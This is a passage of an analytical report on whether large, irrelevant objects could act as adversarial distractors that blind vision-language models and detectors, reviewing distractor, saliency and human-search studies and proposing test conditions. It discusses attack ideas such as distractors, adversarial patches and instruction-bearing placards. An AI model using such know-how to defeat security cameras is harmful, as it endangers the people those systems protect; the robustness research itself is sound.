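# Large irrelevant objects as adversarial distractors for vision systems

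## The proposed attack and the terms needed to judge it

A computer vision system turns camera images into an output that a person or another program can use, such as a label, a written description, an alarm or a braking command. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the system's input to make the output wrong. Much of the research on these attacks concerns patterns that software has tuned against a particular model. A cruder attack would use a large, ordinary object, such as a lorry or a billboard, that is irrelevant to the system's task but might distract it from the thing it should detect. This report calls the irrelevant object the distractor and the thing the system should detect the target.

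*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, May 2026) warns that an attacker could use "physically large, irrelevant distractors" to blind "AI security systems" to real targets. The three researchers, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, compared how people and vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, describe the same photographs. They found that an object's size influences the models' descriptions more than people's. An appendix headed "Broader Impacts" draws the warning about attackers from this finding, along with a warning about accidents. In autonomous driving or medical imaging, a VLM might pass over something small and vital, such as a pedestrian, in favour of a large background element. The appendix does not specify the kind of security system, which could be a camera over a loading bay, a baggage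 scanner or a program that writes up a night's footage.

This warning is a conjecture, made in a single sentence that says "could". The researchers tested no security system and added no objects to pictures. They removed objects one at a time and measured how much the descriptions changed. If a description changes a great deal when a lorry is removed, the lorry mattered to the description, but adding a lorry would not necessarily make the description omit a pedestrian, since it might mention both. The part of the warning about accidents fits the experiment even less well, because it concerns background elements, and the researchers deliberately excluded sky, walls and ground from the objects they removed. The warning may still be right, but the evidence for it has to come from other experiments.

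The team's follow-up, *NOBODY Was There* (Madinei, Wen and Eckstein, 2026), used the same photographs to study how often captions mention people. For scenes with nobody in them, 22 open VLMs mentioned a person in 48.8% of their captions, against 12.5% for human captions, which is the opposite error to overlooking someone. Where a person was visible, 93% of human captions mentioned one, as did between 93% and 98% of each model's captions. The photographs were not composed to set a small figure beside a huge distraction, so these results put no limit on what an attacker might achieve. They are evidence against the simplest reading of the warning, which implies that VLMs already miss people in everyday photographs.

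As of November 2026, no published experiment appears to have run the attack as the warning describes it.

### Detectors, encoders, tokens and attention

Object detectors and vision-language models (VLMs) could fail in different ways. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class label ("person", "truck") and a confidence score. The operator sets a threshold, and the software drops every box that scores below it. The list can hold both a pedestrian and a truck, so the output format doesn't force the detector to leave either out. A VLM that has to describe a scene in one sentence must omit some objects, and a preference for large ones would affect which it omits.

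A VLM's image encoder cuts the image into a grid of small squares and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers called an image token. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on vision-language reasoning, gives 14 × 14 as the typical grid for the models it covers, which makes 196 tokens. The language part of the model then processes the image tokens together with the words of the question.

The model combines information from different tokens through attention. For each token, it computes a weight for every token available to that token, then adds up their vectors in proportion to the weights. The weights sum to one, so a larger share for some tokens means a smaller share for the rest. A large object supplies more tokens than a small one, which is one reason to suspect that it might take weight away from the small one. But the weights also depend on what the tokens contain, including the words of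 the question, so an object that fills a quarter of the grid need not receive a quarter of the weight.

Attention in people is different, and the word "salience" comes from research on it. Mateescu and Bajić (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Human Vision*, call a region salient if it differs from its surroundings in basic features such as colour or orientation. They study how to alter pictures to steer a human viewer's gaze, and remark in a footnote that the machine version is now called an adversarial attack. A salient object draws people's attention quickly and involuntarily, but they can deliberately redirect it a moment later. For example, if someone's phone lights up in a dark cinema, you glance at it and then go back to the film.

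Size adds to an object's salience, but an enormous grey warehouse wall can still draw no one's eye. Salience is also different from importance. Wen, Skaza and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps*, tested how well an algorithm that scores local contrast could identify the object that mattered most to people's understanding of a scene. The algorithm succeeded in 39% of 307 photographs, while descriptions from a second group of people succeeded in 73%. In one volleyball scene, the algorithm's score peaks on the pole of the net, while the human viewers looked at the ball.

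### Size in the image

The warning speaks of "physically large" objects, but a camera records only how many pixels an object covers, and that depends on distance as well. In the simplest model of a camera,

length in pixels = focal length in pixels × real length ÷ distance.

An object's share of the image depends on its distance as well as its physical size, so being physically large is neither necessary nor sufficient for a large share. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide, standing 40 m away, is 42.5 pixels high and 12.5 wide, or about 531 pixels in area if we treat the figure as a rectangle. A board 3 m square at 15 m is 200 pixels on each side and covers 40,000 pixels, 75 times as many as the pedestrian. At 60 m the same board covers only 2,500 pixels, less than five times as many as the pedestrian, because four times the distance means one sixteenth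 of the area. A parcel 30 cm square, carried past the lens at 1.5 m, covers the same 40,000 pixels as the board at 15 m.

An encoder with a coarse grid might well miss the pedestrian even without the board. Suppose the encoder divides a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid, so that each cell spans roughly 137 by 77 pixels. The board at 15 m then has the area of nearly four cells, while the pedestrian has a twentieth of the area of one. Many current models use finer grids, but anyone who tests the attack has to rule out low resolution as the cause before attributing a miss to the distractor.

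### Four conditions

The wording of the warning, filled out a little, gives a definition of the attack:

1. The target stays visible. Nothing covers it, and the system reports it when the distractor is absent.
2. The distractor is an ordinary object, as opposed to a pattern that someone has optimised against the model.
3. The distractor has no bearing on the task. It neither hints at a wrong answer nor carries an instruction.
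4. The distractor's size or salience causes the failure, so that a small, dull object in its place would have left the result alone.

Occlusion, in which another object covers the target, breaks the first condition. A van between the camera and an intruder, for example, would block a human guard's view just as well. Camouflage changes the target's own appearance and needs no distractor. Imperceptible pixel changes alter the digital image too slightly for a person to see and involve no object. A placard that tells a VLM to report an empty yard breaks the third condition because it works through its meaning. Adversarial patches (visible patterns optimised against a model to cause errors) are closest to the proposed attack because they can also sit beside the target and leave it in plain view, but they are not ordinary objects.

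The fourth condition is the hardest to establish, and an experiment with text suggests why. *MoGround* (2026) added irrelevant captions to images and found that VLMs then changed some answers they had got right from the image alone. The gap between a model's scores for its two leading options, measured before the caption was added, predicted which answers would change. If irrelevant objects have the same effect, almost any added object could make the system miss a target it barely recognises, so an error after adding a large board would not show that the board's size mattered. The test therefore needs to compare the large object with a small one, in the same scene and with the same question.

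Several recent experiments meet some of the conditions. In one of the robustness tests in *RECAP*, the researchers pasted an unrelated icon into a corner of the picture, where it covered nothing relevant to the question. This meets every condition except size, since the icon measures 40 by 40 pixels, fewer in total than the board covers at 60 m. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) studies irrelevant cues added to images. The models referred to these cues much more often in wrong answers than in right ones, and treated them as evidence, which suggests that the cues' meaning caused the errors. The closest example to a real attack is in the *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026), which covers a model that answers questions about a road scene from six camera views. The attackers altered all six images, aiming changes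 at the vehicles, pedestrians or signs relevant to a question and adding visual distractors. But they optimised those distractors with software, and they altered digital images rather than placing objects in the street.

### What "blinding" can mean

Suppose an intruder stands at a fence beside a very large board. A vision system monitoring the fence might leave the intruder out of its description, fail to find the intruder when asked, or take the wrong action, such as not raising an alarm. Evidence for one of these failures is weak evidence for the others.

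The Santa Barbara study bears only on omission from a description. Even then, Wen and colleagues asked models and people for one sentence on what might be happening and told them to avoid objects that do not help to explain the scene, so a model may have registered something it left out. The omission can still do damage if nobody checks the picture again. Madinei and colleagues point out that automated pipelines and agents increasingly act on descriptions written by VLMs, and a program that receives only the words "a large board stands by a fence" has no information about the man next to the board.

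Asking for the target changes the situation, perhaps a great deal. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) gave two VLMs 4,887 photographs and had them point to the places they would examine, either to search for a named object or to remember the scene. He compared these points with the eye movements of people who had done the same tasks. When one of the models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, searched for an object that was present, its map of points correlated at 0.73 with the maps of people who were searching and at only 0.15 with those of people who were viewing freely. The model's written reasoning also changed with the task. It noted an eye-catching pie when told to remember a dining scene, but listed places where bottles usually stand when told to find a bottle in the same scene. So VLMs seem to have some counterpart to the cinema-goer's return to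 the film, and a pull towards prominent things in free description may disappear when the model is asked a direct question. However, Zhang did not count missed targets or add distractors.

A narrow question can itself cause a model to omit what it would otherwise report. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, added a star or a faint disc to chest images and asked four VLMs either to count the ribs or to describe everything. GPT-4o reported the star in nearly every image when asked to describe everything, but in none when asked to count ribs. Two Claude models reported it in about half the images while counting. The set had only twelve source images, of which two turned out to be duplicates and two were not radiographs, but the direction of the result held without them. The instruction alone caused the omissions, since no large object was competing with the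 star. A security model told to count delivery vans might likewise fail to report an intruder, whether or not a board is present.

Shin's way of handling this also works for distractors. He scored only images in which the model had reported the star under the open instruction, so he never counted an inability to see it as suppression. Researchers testing the attack can likewise score only scenes in which the system reports the target without the distractor. They can then add the distractor, ask the same question, and count how many targets the system no longer reports.

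Wrong action is furthest from anything in the original study. A missed target need not end in a collision, because a car that misses a pedestrian in one frame may detect her in the next, or radar may detect her when the camera software does not. A system can also find the relevant material and still use it improperly. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant images alongside the one that a question was about. The accuracy of three open VLMs fell even when the model had correctly identified which image mattered.

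## How large objects change scene descriptions

Wen and colleagues measured how much an object matters to a description by erasing it from the photograph and comparing what people and models wrote before and after. They call this measure Counterfactual Semantic Saliency (CSS). It is "counterfactual" because the edited photograph shows the scene as it would have been without the object, and "semantic" because it compares the meaning of the descriptions. The method needs only written descriptions, so it works on people and on commercial models whose inner workings are secret.

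### From photograph to score

The photographs come from OSIE, a collection of 700 everyday scenes used to study where people look. GPT-4o listed the objects in each scene, leaving out background such as sky and ground, and a segmentation program, SAM3, marked each object's pixels (its mask). The researchers joined neighbouring masks that had the same label, so a heart made of candles counted as one object, and discarded every mask that covered more than 30% of the picture. An image generator, Nano Banana 2, then erased the remaining objects one at a time and filled each gap with plausible surroundings. Two annotators checked each edited picture, and the researchers dropped those in which the object was still there. This left 307 scenes, each with three to six removable objects, and 1,306 edited variants.

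Next, 19 VLMs described each original image and each variant in one sentence. A VLM usually words its answer differently each time, so the researchers collected five descriptions of each image from each model. Jasper, a sentence-embedding model, then turned each description into a vector. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when the directions are identical and close to 0 when the sentences are mostly unrelated.

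The score for an object o is then

CSS(o) = 1 − (1/N²) × Σⱼ Σₖ cos(dⱼ, d′ₖ)

where dⱼ is the vector of the j-th description of the original picture, d′ₖ is the vector of the k-th description of the picture without o, and N is the number of descriptions of each. With N = 5, the formula averages the similarity over 25 pairs and subtracts the average from one. A high score means that the descriptions changed a lot when the object disappeared.

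Suppose a photograph shows a man beside a lorry in a yard, and a model describes each picture twice instead of five times, which leaves four pairs to compare. The numbers here are invented. Both descriptions of the original mention the man and the lorry. With the lorry erased, the model describes a man in an empty yard. The four similarities are 0.60, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.55, with a mean of 0.55, so the lorry scores 0.45. With the man erased, the model describes a parked lorry. The similarities are 0.85, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.80, so the man scores 0.20.

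The lorry is this model's critical object, the one with the highest score in the scene. If the scores from people's descriptions of the same pictures are 0.25 for the lorry and 0.50 for the man, the model counts as wrong about this scene, even though it mentioned the man every time he was in the picture.

### How closely the models matched people

The 227 people who wrote the human descriptions were recruited online and followed the same instruction as the models. They produced 16,603 usable sentences, and about ten people described each picture. Nobody saw two versions of the same scene, because remembering the lorry might have changed how a person described the yard without it.

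People don't fully agree about what matters in a scene, so the researchers measured how much agreement to expect. They computed the scores from five people's descriptions and checked how often the remaining people's descriptions picked out the same critical object. They did so in 73% of scenes. The models, judged against the same five people, matched in 57% to 65% of scenes. Picking at random from the three to six objects in each scene would match about 25% of the time, so even the weakest model was two thirds of the way from chance to human agreement.

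The researchers also compared the full rankings of objects using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of object pairs in a scene that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in the opposite order. It averaged 0.58 between people and ranged from 0.37 to 0.51 for the models. If we ignore ties, people ordered about 79% of pairs the same way as other people did, and the models ordered 69% to 76% the same way as people. The models' agreement with people was somewhat lower, and the researchers report that the difference was significant for every model on both measures (p < 0.01).

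One scene that all 19 models got wrong contains a fishing rod and a white bird that covers many more pixels than the rod. Without the rod, people stopped describing fishing equipment and started describing "a bunch of trash", but the models' descriptions changed more when the bird was removed. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the bird's size. They also suggest that the rod scored low because the models could often infer the missing object from the remaining ones, and sometimes described it as if it were still there. A model that writes about fishing with or without the rod gives the rod a low score, even if it recognised the rod.

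A low CSS therefore means that the description hardly depends on the object. The model may have overlooked the object, or other clues may have been enough to produce the same sentence. The difference matters to someone worried about a blinded security camera.

### Size, position, contrast and people

The researchers then looked for the kinds of object that models weigh differently from people. They tested four attributes: size, closeness to the centre, low-level salience, and whether the object is a person. They computed each attribute's correlation with CSS across all 1,306 removals, once for the human descriptions and once for each model. The models' scores correlated more strongly than people's with size, closeness to the centre and salience, and less strongly with whether the object was a person.

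To see which of these differences might explain the models' lower agreement with people, the researchers took two numbers for each model. One was how far the model's correlation with an attribute departed from the human correlation, and the other was how far the model fell short of people in picking the critical object. They then correlated the two numbers across the 19 models:

| Attribute | How the researchers measured it | Correlation with the accuracy gap | p (one-tailed) |
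|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Area of the object's mask | −0.613 | 0.021 |
| Closeness to the centre | Distance from the middle of the mask to the middle of the picture, with the sign reversed | −0.230 | 0.264 |
| Low-level salience | Highest value inside the mask on a map of contrast in brightness, colour and orientation | −0.153 | 0.127 |
| Person | Whether the object's label describes a person | −0.375 | 0.340 |

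The more a model's descriptions depended on size, the less often it agreed with people about the critical object. None of the other three correlations was statistically significant. Wen and colleagues conclude that excessive sensitivity to size is the main reason models and people disagree.

That conclusion needs some caution. A correlation of −0.613 accounts for about 38% of the variation among models, which range only from 57% to 65%. It does less to explain why the best model is still eight points below people. Nobody made a model less sensitive to size and checked whether it then agreed with people more often, so some other shortcoming could cause both the sensitivity to size and the lower agreement.

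The p-value is also fragile. It comes from shuffling the attribute values among the objects 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled values gave a correlation this strong. Testing four attributes makes it more likely that at least one will show such a correlation by chance, but the paper mentions no correction for this. The simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.084, above the conventional limit of 0.05. This correction is strict, and it would be unnecessary if the researchers had singled out size in advance, but the paper presents the four hypotheses side by side.

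There is also the question of how much 19 models count for. They come from a handful of developers, and models from one developer tend to resemble each other. The shuffling seems to allow for this at least in part, since the shuffled correlations had a standard deviation of 0.32, whereas 19 independent models would give about 0.24. (The p-values for salience and person look odd. The correlation for person is the stronger of the two but has the larger p-value, with almost the same spread under shuffling, so perhaps the two figures changed places. Neither is close to significance, so nothing hangs on it.)

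The warning about attackers depends on models being more sensitive to size than people are, not on this correlation. That greater sensitivity is a separate result, based on 1,306 removals. Whether it also explains the accuracy gap matters to someone trying to make models more like people, but much less to an attacker.

The finding about sensitivity also has problems, because the four attributes overlap. A larger mask contains more pixels, so its highest salience value tends to be higher for that reason alone, and a large object is more likely to reach the middle of the picture. Correlating CSS with one attribute at a time can't separate their effects, so some of the apparent effect of size could come from position or contrast.

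Variation among people could also exaggerate the difference. Each human score combines sentences from about ten people with different habits of expression, whereas each model's score comes from one model answering repeatedly. Random variation weakens correlations, so the human correlation with size may look smaller than it is. This might explain part of the difference but not all of it, because the same variation would also weaken the correlation with the presence of a person, and people scored higher than the models there.

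### Whether the gap is an artefact

A measure with this many steps could produce a gap between people and models by accident. To check for this, the researchers recomputed the scores with two other sentence-embedding models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemini family. They also tried MAT, an older program for erasing objects, and looked for changes that the editing had made outside the erased region. The gap remained after these checks.

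In another test, seven open models described each picture once, always choosing the most probable next word, instead of five times with some randomness. Their agreement with people fell significantly. A deployed camera system would probably also write one description per image, so the main results may overstate how well models would agree with people in that setting. But noise may explain some of the drop, because a score based on one pair of sentences is noisier than one based on 25, and noise lowers agreement.

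The most informative check concerns scenes on which people disagree. For each scene, the researchers repeatedly drew one person's description of each version and computed the scores from those alone. They defined the scene's human certainty as the proportion of draws that gave the same critical object as everyone's descriptions together, and sorted the scenes into four groups by this measure.

In the least certain quarter of scenes, the models matched the human choice 34% of the time and people 29%, which is not a significant difference. The models matched it 51% of the time and people 65% in the second quarter, 74% and 99% in the third, and 92% and 100% in the most certain quarter. So the gap also appears in scenes where the right answer is clear.

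The same descriptions were used to group the scenes and to score the humans, so sorting by human agreement probably raised human consistency in the high-agreement scenes and lowered it in the low-agreement ones. The models' scores are perhaps more useful. With no attempt to distract it, the average model picked the right object more than nine times out of ten in scenes on which nearly everyone agreed, such as, presumably, a photograph of a man climbing a fence.

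### From erasing an object to adding one

The researchers only erased objects, while an attacker would add one, but each similarity score applies to both changes. The similarity between two sentences is the same whichever comes first, so the score for erasing a lorry from a yard is also the score for adding that lorry to the empty yard. The difference between erasing and adding is therefore a weaker objection to the warning than it looks.

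The more serious problem is that CSS doesn't measure whether adding the lorry made the model stop mentioning the man. The existing pictures could be used to check this, by counting how often a model mentions a small object when a large one is absent and omits it when the large one is present. Wen and colleagues don't report such a count, but they have released code and data, so another team could attempt it without erasing anything new.

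Even that count wouldn't show how strongly size influences a description when the large object is irrelevant to the scene, because the objects in these photographs belonged there. Photographers tend to give the most room to their subject, so a model that favors large objects will often favor relevant ones too. An attacker's billboard would be large but irrelevant, and a model might ignore it altogether because the models were instructed to leave out objects that don't help to explain the scene.

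The researchers excluded masks above 30% of the picture, but an object can be physically large, and dwarf a distant pedestrian, while staying well below that limit. The board described earlier, 3 m square and 15 m from the camera, covers about 2% of a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Their results don't cover distractors that fill half the view.

Erasing a person from a photograph changes a model's description less than it changes a human's. This finding sounds more alarming for a security system than the one about size, but it might reflect models mentioning people who aren't there at least as much as models overlooking people who are. Madinei and colleagues found, with the same photographs, that models mention visible people about as often as human writers do and frequently mention absent people. Mentioning absent people would by itself lower the score for people. If a model still writes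 "someone is preparing a meal" after the cook has been erased from the kitchen, its description has barely changed, so the cook gets a low score.

The study gives no evidence that large objects influence descriptions by receiving more attention weight inside the transformer. The researchers compared the CSS rankings of one open model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, with rankings from three kinds of internal map, one of them made from the raw attention weights. Average tau was negative for all three, ranging from −0.24 to −0.34. For raw attention, about two thirds of the object pairs came out in the opposite order. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that such maps are poor guides to what drives a description. They may be right, since the maps often highlighted irrelevant parts of the picture. The size effect has so far been shown only in what models write, and no internal mechanism for it has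 been demonstrated.

Finally, the models were describing scenes, while a security system is usually searching for something in particular. Zhang's experiment gave some reason to doubt that a preference measured in free description carries over to search. There is direct evidence that size can affect people quite differently when they are searching.

### What people miss when they search

Miguel Eckstein, one of the three researchers behind the CSS study, had found nine years earlier that people were worse than neural networks at finding oversized objects. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017) showed 60 students computer-generated scenes, such as a bathroom. Before each scene, the student read the name of an object, such as "toothbrush", and then had one second to find it. Half the scenes contained the object.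 In a third of those, it was three to four times its proper size, while everything around it stayed the same.

The students missed enlarged objects, such as a giant toothbrush on a sink, more often than normal-sized ones, by 13 percentage points, even though large objects ought to be easy to find. They missed 24% of the enlarged objects and 12% of the normal ones even when they had looked straight at them, so the difference wasn't caused by looking in the wrong place. The students found nearly all the targets when the researchers enlarged the whole scene too, which kept the toothbrush just as big on the screen but in proportion to the sink. This suggests that they didn't miss the enlarged objects because enlargement made them look strange.

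Eckstein and colleagues propose that people use the scene to estimate how big the target should be, and quickly dismiss anything of the wrong size. In UC Santa Barbara's news article about the study, *In Plain Sight*, Eckstein says of such an object that "your brain automatically ignores it". The strategy does little harm in daily life, where giant toothbrushes are rare, and it helps people avoid mistaking look-alikes for the target. The students also adapted, as the disadvantage for enlarged targets lasted through most of the session but shrank in the final block of seven trials, although nobody had told them to expect objects of abnormal size.

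The researchers ran three object detectors, Faster R-CNN, R-FCN and YOLO, on 12 of the same scenes and 31 others. Enlarging the target did not lower the detectors' confidence in it. Their weakness was giving objects labels that the objects' size should have ruled out. In a photograph of someone's hand near a computer keyboard, Faster R-CNN gave a probability of 0.5 that the keyboard was a mobile phone, although the keyboard was five times the size of the hand. People almost never made this kind of mistake. There were only ten real photographs, and five were chosen because they fooled the detector, so they illustrate the weakness but don't show how common it is.

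This experiment is weak support for the claim that neural networks rely too much on size, especially in object detection, though Wen and colleagues cite it as part of their evidence. If anything, the detectors relied too little on size, because they identified a phone whatever its dimensions. The large object was also the target itself, whereas the proposed attack uses a large object to distract a system from a target. The experiment suggests that an oversized look-alike could cause a false alarm, but it gives no reason to expect a large irrelevant object to make a detector miss its target.

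A later comparison suggests that the form of the output matters. In *Could simplified stimuli change how the brain performs visual search tasks?*, neural networks searched simple displays for a target. Object detectors performed at ceiling however many items the display contained, while a network built to give each image a single label showed limits like those of people. A one-sentence description lies somewhere between a single label and a full list of boxes. If the size effect in the CSS study arises because the model has to leave things out, it might shrink when the model is free to write a paragraph.

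Concentrating on a task can also make people miss something large that they weren't looking for. In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013) had radiologists search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set of scans. Four of the 24 radiologists and none of the untrained participants noticed it, according to the summary in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*. Eye tracking showed that most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it.

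Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and whether it counts as a failure depends on what the gorilla stands for. A gorilla in a lung scan is a large, irrelevant object, and the radiologists' search seems to have kept them from noticing it. If a security guard overlooked an attacker's billboard in the same way, the attack would fail. But the same concentration becomes dangerous if the gorilla stands for something unexpected that the viewer ought to report. Shin's VLMs similarly left out an inserted star when told to count ribs. According to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review that found five radiology papers on the subject, some of the unexpected items in these experiments were medically important, such as a large breast mass.

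The human standard in the CSS study is based on how people describe scenes, so it doesn't measure how well they would guard a fence. People describing a photograph give less weight to size than VLMs do, but during a search they can reject a target for being too big or look straight at a gorilla without noticing it. A model that resembled people more closely might therefore describe the fishing scene better and still be a poor choice for a security camera.

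Neither experiment shows a large irrelevant object causing people to miss what they were looking for. Drew and colleagues tested whether radiologists noticed the gorilla, not whether it made them miss nodules. The closest human parallel to the proposed attack is probably another effect described in the review: noticing one abnormality in an image makes a radiologist less likely to notice others. But the radiologist was asked to find the first abnormality, so it is hardly an irrelevant distractor.

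## Adding irrelevant objects to visual questions

In *Do Reasoning Vision-Language Models Inversely Scale in Test-Time Compute?*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant objects of several sizes to visual questions, unlike the CSS study, which erased objects from photographs. They counted how often models answered wrongly. They mainly wanted to know whether models do worse when they reason for longer, so size was only one of the things they varied. But the fourth condition of the attack requires this kind of experiment.

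### The Idis pictures

The Idis (images with distractors) dataset starts from 4,050 photographs, 450 in each of nine classes: bird, carnivore, dog, fish, insect, instrument, primate, reptile and vehicle. Each photograph has one clear subject, which serves as the target, and no other objects behind it. An image generator added between one and four objects to each photograph and was instructed not to change or obscure the target. The model being tested then had to pick the target's class from the nine classes.

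The added objects relate to the target in one of three ways. An aligned distractor belongs with the right class, like a birdcage next to a bird. A conflicting distractor belongs with a wrong class, like the same birdcage next to a vehicle. An irrelevant distractor, like the attacker's billboard, belongs with none of the nine classes. The researchers used umbrellas, clocks, televisions and suitcases as irrelevant distractors.

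Bae and colleagues tested four openly available reasoning VLMs, each with about seven to nine billion parameters. These models write out intermediate steps, called a trace, before they answer.

### What happened when the objects grew

The image generator couldn't control the size of what it added, so the researchers made a second set, Idis-manual, by cutting objects out of other pictures and pasting one into each photograph. A small object took up 25% of the picture's width, a medium one 35% and a large one 45%. The percentages of correct answers were:

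| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Drop from small to large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 96.1 | 95.5 | 94.0 | 2.1 |
| Intern-S1-mini | 94.4 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 3.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 96.3 | 95.6 | 94.7 | 1.6 |
| R1-OneVision-7B-RL | 92.9 | 91.7 | 88.3 | 4.6 |

Accuracy fell at every step for every model. If the researchers used all 4,050 photographs at each size, even GLM-4.1V's drop is about 65 extra mistakes, more than chance would usually produce. The losses are still modest, since the weakest model got 88% right with the largest distractor. But the models made so few errors to begin with that the relative increase was large, at 43% for GLM-4.1V and 65% for R1-OneVision.

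The pasted objects were large. The pictures are square, so a square object at 45% of the picture's width covers about 20% of its area. Even at 25% of the width, it covers about 6%, three times the share of the camera frame that the 3 m board filled at 15 m. The targets were also large because they were the subjects of their photographs. Idis therefore provides little evidence about small targets, which the warning is mostly about.

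Occlusion could explain some of the drop. The researchers pasted each object where it wouldn't cover the target if they could, and otherwise in the top right corner. When they used the corner for this reason, the object may have hidden part of the target, and a larger object would have hidden more of it.

I think the kind of object is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply this table to billboards.

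Bae and colleagues say they used conflicting distractors unless they note otherwise. They report the size results without such a note or a breakdown by relation, so the table probably describes conflicting distractors. Enlarging a tyre next to a fish strengthens the hint towards "vehicle", whereas a suitcase of any size suggests none of the nine answers. The attack depends on whether enlarging an irrelevant object like the suitcase does any harm. Idis-manual also contains pictures with irrelevant objects, so someone could check this without making new ones.

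### What the objects meant

Of the three types of distractor, conflicting ones lowered accuracy the most. Accuracy stayed roughly stable with aligned or irrelevant distractors, whether the researchers added one object or four. Irrelevant distractors did some harm in the answers with the longest traces, but less than conflicting ones.

The task's format may explain much of this, because the model has to choose from a list of answers. A model that focuses on a tyre can answer "vehicle", but one that focuses on a suitcase has no matching answer and must use something else in the picture. In a security system that answers "person" or "no person", a model that focuses on a billboard can answer "no person". So although irrelevant objects have a small effect in Idis, their effect on a security system could be larger.

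The wording of the question, "Which category best describes the main object in the image?", also matters, because size is a sensible clue to which object is the main one. A person might also hesitate if a tyre pasted into a photograph of a fish took up a fifth of the picture.

In one published example, Qwen3-VL correctly classified a photograph of a ray, which is a fish, until a tyre was added beside it. The model then described the ray as a sea slug or some other mollusc, called the tyre "more prominent", and answered "vehicle". It had detected the animal but misidentified it. The list had no class for molluscs, so the model chose the class that matched the tyre.

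Another example comes closer to blinding the model. The target was an insect, and the added objects were a chew toy, a bowl, a tennis ball and a kennel. The model's output mentioned a flower, dismissed "insect" as unrelated, and concluded that everything in the picture had to do with dogs. The model may have failed to detect the insect, but the four distractors also all suggested the same wrong answer, which a billboard wouldn't do.

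A cleaner test would ask "Is there a fish in this picture?", since the size of a tyre has no bearing on that.

Bae and colleagues also tested models on Waterbirds, an existing set of pictures in which birds appear against land or water. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Qwen3-VL was right 93.6% of the time when the background matched the bird and 76.4% when it didn't. Intern-S1-mini dropped from 93.2% to 56.7%. These drops are far larger than those in the size experiment. However, a mismatched background both fills much of the picture and suggests a particular wrong answer, and without a neutral background for comparison, there is no way to tell how much its size contributed.

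The order was different in a mathematics task that the researchers added when they revised the study, where irrelevant distractors did the most harm. This is the best sign in Idis that an irrelevant object can reduce accuracy, since such an object doesn't suggest a wrong value for an angle. But the distractors sat on extra canvas attached to the original figure, so the picture's size and layout also changed. The size experiment covered only the object task.

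### Why larger objects might do more harm

Bae and colleagues explain the size effect through what the models write in their traces. They use two ratios:

distractor area ratio = distractor area ÷ (distractor area + target area)

distractor attribute ratio = number of distractor attributes ÷ number of all attributes

The areas are pixel counts from a program that outlines the object named in a text prompt. An attribute is a word or phrase in the trace that refers to something visible, such as "long tail" or "tennis ball". A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, extracted these attributes and sorted them by class.

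When the distractor and the target cover equal areas, the area ratio is 0.5. For the board at 15 m and the pedestrian at 40 m, the ratio is 40,000 ÷ 40,531, or about 0.99. If a trace mentions eight features of a dog and two of a birdcage, the attribute ratio is 0.2.

In all four models, the attribute ratio tended to rise with the area ratio and then level off, at a higher value when there were more distractors. Even a distractor as large as the target usually accounted for less than 20% of the attributes, so the models still favoured the target. If the levelling off holds outside Idis, an attacker would gain little from enlarging a single object beyond a certain size.

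The attribute ratio was in turn closely tied to accuracy. Qwen3-VL answered more than 97% of questions correctly when the ratio was below 20%, and almost none when it was above 50%. The total number of attributes hardly changed as the researchers added objects. They conjecture that the model mentions a roughly fixed number of attributes, that larger objects account for more of them, and that the model then picks the answer supported by the most attributes.

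The second half of this conjecture is hard to test by counting words. The instructions for extracting attributes allow class names such as "bird" and "dog" when they appear in the trace. A model that has already reached the answer "vehicle" will probably then write about vehicles, which raises the ratio. The near-zero accuracy at ratios above 50% may therefore partly reflect models justifying their answers.

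In the mathematics task, the researchers also measured how Qwen3-VL distributed its attention. They fed each finished trace back through the model and added up the attention weight that each generated token gave to the image, the prompt and the text already written. The image received 0.96% of the weight without distractors, 2.04% with one and 1.76% with four, while about 90% went to the model's own earlier text. The increase with one distractor largely reflects the extra canvas, which raised the image's share of all tokens from 8.8% to 13.3%. Adding three more objects to the same canvas did not increase attention to the image further.

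These figures treat the image as a whole, so they can't show whether a distractor drew attention away from the relevant part. They also miss information that spreads from a distractor into other tokens early in the computation, which Bae and colleagues acknowledge neither the attention weights nor the wording of the trace would reveal. Only about a quarter of the mathematics traces mentioned the visual distractors, so counting mentions would miss any loss of accuracy those objects caused in the other traces. The proposed cause of the size effect remains a conjecture.

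### Annotations designed to mislead

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (June 2026) introduces Distract-Bench, a test that uses distractors with a good deal of meaning. The team took 800 illustrated questions from three existing tests, mostly of mathematics and reasoning. Annotators added distractors to 100 by hand, and two OpenAI models produced more in the same style. Human experts then checked every picture and kept 506.

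Each addition had to be true, meaningful and irrelevant to the right answer. In one of the patterns the team gave the models to imitate, the task is to pick the group of cats that matches a description. The distractor is a red oval around a wrong group, labelled "Five Cats". The group contains five cats, but they don't fit the rest of the description.

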